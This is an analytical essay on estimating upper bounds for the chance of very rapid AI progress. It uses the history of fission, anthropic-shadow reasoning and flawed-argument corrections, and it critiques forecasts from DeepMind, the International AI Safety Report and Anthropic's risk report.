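In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium atoms, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. The split released about 200 million electronvolts, while a chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per atom. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, so a bomb could waste nearly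 all of that energy and still pass the threshold.

Nobody yet knew whether each fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, whether a bomb would be light enough to carry, or whether a government would build one in time. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that Enrico Fermi initially put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. In the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York measured more than one new neutron per fission. A year later, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. A bomb actually needed much more, but an aircraft could still carry it.

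The table turns this into a forecast. Apart from Fermi's 10%, the probabilities are illustrative, and each is conditional on the steps before it.

| Date | Chain reaction possible | Bomb light enough | Built by the end of 1948 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1939 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 0.9% |
| April 1939 | 90% | 30% | 30% | 8% |
| March 1940 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 32% |

An upper bound should have moved even sooner. In January 1939 a cautious forecaster might have assigned a probability of up to 50% to the chain reaction and up to 60% to each of the other two steps. Multiplying these gives an upper bound of 18%, six times the one from the previous autumn. Another year without a large jump in explosive power would have lowered the 1% estimate by only a thousandth of its value. The historical frequency still described chemical explosives well, but it gave no information about uranium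 fission. Once someone knows of a mechanism that could pass the threshold, the upper bound has to be based mainly on the steps that remain.

We remember fission because it worked, so it makes promising mechanisms look more reliable than they are. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, but other laboratories couldn't reliably reproduce the result. Physicists have understood high-temperature fusion since the 1930s, but no commercial power station uses it yet. A planner who raised the limit to 18% for every promising mechanism would prepare for many jumps that never came.

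The feedback loop in AI research is the mechanism that could make progress very rapid, and its strength corresponds to the number of neutrons released per fission. Physicists could measure that number within months, but estimates of the loop's strength still depend on surveys of engineers and on data that one company mostly keeps private. Planners are therefore closer to the position of physicists in January 1939, before they had measured the number, than in April. The limit on the probability of very rapid progress should reflect the wide range of plausible values for the loop's strength.

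### Disasters that leave no observers

Some historical records are misleading because certain events would have left nobody to write them down. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose a disaster has probability P in some period and, if it happens, wipes out all observers with probability Q. Among histories that still contain observers, the share with the disaster in their past is

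P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

If P is 10% and Q is 90%, this is 1.1%, so survivors who rely on their own past would underestimate the risk about ninefold. If Q is 100%, every survivor finds an empty record whatever P is, so the record contains no information about the risk. This effect distorts the Earth's record of huge asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars. It also applies to the absence of a nuclear war that killed everyone. Craters on the Moon are a better guide to asteroid risk, because impacts there don't affect whether anyone survives to count them.

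This problem barely affects counts of technological jumps. Human survival did not depend on the size of the Great Eastern or the temperature of a superconductor, so Q is zero and the formula gives P. Even if a kind of jump had a 5% chance of killing everyone, a true frequency of 10% would appear as 9.5%, an error far smaller than the sampling error in a list of 50 technologies.

AI's record so far is also almost free of the distortion, because past AI systems were too weak to kill everyone. Once systems exist that could, years without a catastrophe would be weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because nobody would be left to observe a catastrophe that killed everyone.

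## Combining the evidence and checking published claims

Every limit on the chance of very rapid AI progress depends on an argument that may be wrong. For example, the limit of 0.3% a year on a large jump holds only if AI resembles the technologies whose 999 virtual years the limit is based on. To use such a limit, a planner also needs to know how likely the argument is to be wrong, and how likely rapid progress is if it is wrong.

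### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to include this possibility in a risk assessment. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A published estimate gives only P(X | A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. Suppose an assessment puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million, making the total about a thousand times the published figure. Better data that lowered the published figure to one in a trillion would barely change that total.

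*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who helped assess the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would create a disastrous black hole. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety assessment and the chance of disaster given a flaw were both one in a million, the total probability of disaster would be about 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times as high as 10⁻⁴⁰.

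Serious flaws are much more common than one in a million. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They distinguish errors in an argument's theory, model and calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory of how the Earth cooled wrongly put its age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. In 1954 American weapons designers had the right theory for the Castle Bravo nuclear test, but their model left out a contribution from lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. In an argument that bounds the probability of very rapid AI progress, the theory is that past frequencies apply to AI, and the model might be a binomial distribution with independent cases.

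Longer arguments have more room for error. One safety analysis for the RHIC, an American particle collider, put the risk from an exotic form of matter below two in a billion a year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis didn't account for disasters that leave no observers. Their corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion a year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real.

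If an estimate of 40% has an unknown flaw, the true probability could just as well be lower as higher, but almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take published figures at face value, an estimate of one in a billion still rises to about one in ten million.

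Upper limits on the probability of very rapid AI progress are far above one in a billion, but the arguments for them are also much weaker than those in particle physics. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is not comparable with past technologies, and that in that case the yearly chance of a large jump is 20%. The 0.3% limit then rises to 2.3%, so the ministry that needed a chance below 2% can no longer drop its preparations.

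Adding a second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, both fail 1% of the time, but that rises to about 5% if half of each argument's failures come from a shared assumption. Counts of past technologies and extrapolations of AI benchmarks both depend on research continuing much as before, so they could easily fail together.

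### A mixture of two regimes

The same formula can combine a historical rate with the possibility that AI has entered a new regime, for example because AI systems now do much of the research. If p is the yearly chance of the event in the old regime, q is the chance that AI has entered the new one, and s is the yearly chance there, the total is

(1 − q) × p + q × s.

As an illustration, if the historical rate is 1% a year and there is a 20% chance of a new regime in which the event has a 25% yearly chance, the event's overall probability is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25%, or 5.8% a year. The new regime contributes five of those percentage points.

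The 25% is a guess, though. If we know nothing about the new regime, we can't rule out that the event would be certain under it. The lowest valid upper bound is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%, and even this assumes that the chance of a new regime is at most 20%.

Now suppose we learn something that is four times as likely in the new regime as in the old one. The odds of a new regime rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so its probability rises from 20% to 50%.

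| What we assume | Chance of a new regime | Yearly chance there | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| History is a fair guide | 0% | | 1% |
| Central case | 20% | 25% | 5.8% |
| Nothing known about the new regime | 20% | Up to 100% | At most 20.8% |
| Central case after the new evidence | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| New evidence, but nothing known about the new regime | 50% | Up to 100% | At most 50.5% |

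METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before might be evidence of this kind. Nobody has measured how much more likely the finding is in a new regime, and someone who thinks hiring and better training methods could easily explain it should use a ratio below four. A ratio of two gives a total of 9%, and a ratio of ten gives 18%. If an analyst's initial 20% already reflected METR's finding, updating on it again would count it twice.

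If the chance of the event were 5.8% every year, independently, it would have a 45% chance of happening within ten years. In the mixture it has a 27% chance, because there is an 80% chance that AI is in the old regime, where the event remains unlikely throughout. Each year without the event is evidence for the old regime, but one such year lowers the yearly chance only from 5.8% to 4.8%. The yearly chance falls below 2% after seven such years, assuming that AI doesn't enter the new regime in the meantime.

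### Finding the input that matters and reporting a range

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The last row varies all three together.

| Input | Low and high value | Total with the low value | Total with the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance in the old regime | 0.1% and 2% | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Chance of a new regime | 5% and 50% | 2.2% | 13% |
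| Yearly chance in the new regime | 5% and 60% | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| All three | As above | 0.3% | 31% |

The historical rate matters least, although it has the most data. Even proof that the event never happens in the old regime would lower the total only to 5%. The two inputs about the new regime matter about equally. To get the total below 2%, the ministry would need good reason to put the chance of a new regime below about 4%, or the yearly chance of the event in that regime below 6%.

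An honest summary of this example would give the 5.8% estimate, the range of 0.3% to 31%, and the three inputs, so that readers can replace any they disagree with. The 31% is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if all three of the high values used to calculate it are high enough. If the author is 95% sure of each value, the chance that all three are high enough could be as low as 85%. To be 95% confident in the combined bound, the author would have to be about 98.3% sure of each.

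Reporting only 5.8% would also hide that the chance is probably either 1% or 25%. This doesn't affect a ministry that has to decide today whether to spend $1 billion to save $50 billion, since 5.8% is well above the break-even chance of 2%. But if the ministry could first find out which regime AI is in, it would have an 80% chance of learning that the 1% figure applies. It would then keep the $1 billion and give up an expected saving of only $0.5 billion. The information would therefore be worth up to $400 million, which is a good reason to pay for better measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

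### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on the assumption that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers increase computing power, research effort and data. The company calls this approximate continuity. If it holds, developers can test safety measures on current models and find mistakes before much stronger models arrive.

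The event they consider unlikely is therefore a large jump relative to these inputs. They explicitly set no limit on progress per calendar year. If automated research leads to a significant acceleration, they see a significant chance of a large jump relative to calendar time, but this wouldn't contradict their assumption, because automation also increases research effort. Suppose an index gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in research input, and input normally grows tenfold a year. If automation increases input a thousandfold in one year, the index gains 30 points, which is three years of normal progress and matches what the relation between input and capability predicts.

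Shah and colleagues can also accept some surprises, as long as no model goes in a single step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and each affects only a narrow ability. They don't estimate the probability that these conditions will hold.

DeepMind uses AI Impacts' survey as its reference class and concludes that large jumps are rare in areas where many people work hard on improvements. "Rare" fits the survey's rate of about 0.1% a year better than its finding that a third of the selected trends had a large jump. The survey also measured jumps against time rather than inputs. Brunel's Great Eastern, for example, was far ahead of its time because somebody paid for a much larger ship, and it might not have been a jump relative to the money spent. AI Impacts' frequencies are therefore probably too high for jumps relative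 to inputs, which makes them a conservative estimate for DeepMind's purpose. They are a guide to AI's future pace only if inputs keep growing at ordinary rates.

The statistical evidence comes from studies of how AI performance changes with training compute. One study predicted combined benchmark scores for a tenfold increase in compute, but with errors of up to 20 percentage points. A forecast of 40% could therefore turn out to be 60%, so the test would miss fairly large jumps. Another study used models trained with a twentieth of the compute to predict the average error on 17 tasks to within one point. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from guessing to more than 90% correct. They describe two, on a set of mathematics word problems and on a reasoning test chosen to be hard for language models, and both improvements came with about ten times as much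 training compute.

They accept that a new paradigm could invalidate these comparisons, and that they would then have to rethink the whole plan. A smaller change could also cause trouble. If outsiders discover a way to get much more out of a model already on sale, many users will gain abilities the developer never tested for safety.

Events since April 2025 fit the assumption fairly well. The 2026 gain on ARC-AGI-3 was large but narrow, while the broader ECI stayed near its trend. The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't contradict the assumption either, since AI's help with research counts as an input. But counting it that way makes the assumption hard to test. As long as nobody outside the companies can measure research effort, including the work that AI does, almost any acceleration could be attributed to more effort.

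### The International AI Safety Report on sudden improvements

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. An earlier edition, from January 2025, described sudden, large and broad improvements in AI algorithms as rare but not impossible. That statement almost certainly comes from Erdil and Sevilla, who used nearly the same words about their study of record scores in machine learning.

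Their study supports a narrower claim. They measured improvements on one benchmark at a time, so their data do not show whether an improvement was broad. They also did not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger models or more computing power. By January 2025, their newest data were more than three years old.

"Rare" also depends on what counts as large. In an example from Erdil and Sevilla, a benchmark's first improvement is one log-odds unit, and the typical improvement shrinks as records accumulate. The chance that the next improvement is as large as the first falls to 2% only after about 55 improvements. No benchmark in their data had more than 13, and at that point the chance in their model is still about 10%.

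The model does not cover lasting accelerations, so the January 2025 statement gives some reason to expect few large one-off jumps on a benchmark but does not bound the probability that progress speeds up and stays fast.

The 2026 edition describes the uncertainty differently. It warns that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. The report says that anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration is plausible by 2030, and that experts largely disagree about which is most likely.

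In the same edition, the OECD pairs each of its four scenarios with a historical example. Progress could stall (the speed of passenger aircraft), slow (the discovery of antibiotics), continue (Moore's law for computer chips) or accelerate (DNA sequencing). These examples make the scenarios easier to imagine, but we can't use them to estimate how often each outcome occurs, because the OECD chose one to fit each scenario. Counting them would give one acceleration in four whatever the true rate.

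The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one set of probabilities, from a pilot survey. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasts rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on projects that take a month. These are estimates, not upper bounds, and the event is closer to the recent pace of progress than it may sound. At the pace Epoch has measured since September 2024, AI gains 28 ECI points in two years, which would take nearly five years at the non-reasoning models' pace of 6 points a year. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how one measures progress between 2018 and 2024.

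The 2026 edition also projected that if time horizons kept doubling every seven months, AI could complete software tasks of several hours with an 80% success rate by 2027. METR's 80% time horizon had already reached three hours by April 2026. The projection was conditional on seven-month doubling, so this result doesn't refute it, but anyone who used it as an upper limit would have had to revise that limit within months.

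### Anthropic's argument about automated research

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and accepted the conclusion, but not the evidence Anthropic had given for it.

Part of that evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR thought it was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. Another reason was that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

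A single answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose 20 employees are asked whether a model could replace a researcher, and all say no. The 95% upper limit on the share of similar employees who would say yes is 14%. If one had said yes, the limit would be 22%. These limits apply only to employees' opinions. Colleagues who have used the same model on similar work may all overlook the same ability, so a unanimous "no" doesn't put the chance that the model has that ability below 14%.

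METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. The reviewers would probably have disagreed with the February report's conclusion if they had relied only on the evidence in it. They agreed because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field since its release.

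That kind of evidence can quickly become outdated as developers build stronger models. Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) reports that in November an unreleased Anthropic model helped a research system prove a 2008 quantum computing conjecture by its third day of work. One proof is far from automating a field, and it isn't evidence about Opus 4.6, but it shows why we should not apply a conclusion about one model to the next.

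Anthropic's claim was about catastrophe, not rapid progress. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI greatly accelerates research within a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance of a catastrophe this way is then 0.05%, which many people would call very low, even though rapid progress is as likely as not. A low upper bound on the probability of catastrophe therefore doesn't limit the probability of rapid progress. If rapid progress is itself unlikely, that limits only the risk of catastrophes that require it.

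METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025, four months before the Risk Report. Causes other than AI may have played a large part at first, so this doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, but it suggests that the possibility METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking was already relevant when the company published its argument.

By December Anthropic was treating the pace of AI progress as a problem. According to Linford's *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (2026), it delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. It also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. Such a rule could lower the chance of very rapid progress, so any bound that assumes the rule must state that assumption.

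### What to disclose and when to reconsider

Anyone who publishes an upper bound on the chance of very rapid AI progress should disclose:

- the event, including the metric, threshold, time window and baseline, and whether it concerns progress per year or relative to inputs
- the reference class, how they chose it, and what the classes they rejected would have given
- the count, the exposure and the confidence level
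- the chance that AI has entered a new regime, and the probability of the event if it has
- any deliberate slowdown that the bound assumes
- which evidence is private, and who has checked it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that the people who test influential forecasting models be independent of the companies whose future the models predict.

They should reconsider the bound if:

- AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or substantially automate more than half of AI research, the two triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest for revising longer timelines
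- several new models in a row score above the range that the old trend predicted
- researchers find a mechanism that could pass the threshold, as physicists did with uranium fission
- the best models reach the top of the scale, so that the metric could no longer show an acceleration
- a slowdown that the bound assumed ends or never begins.
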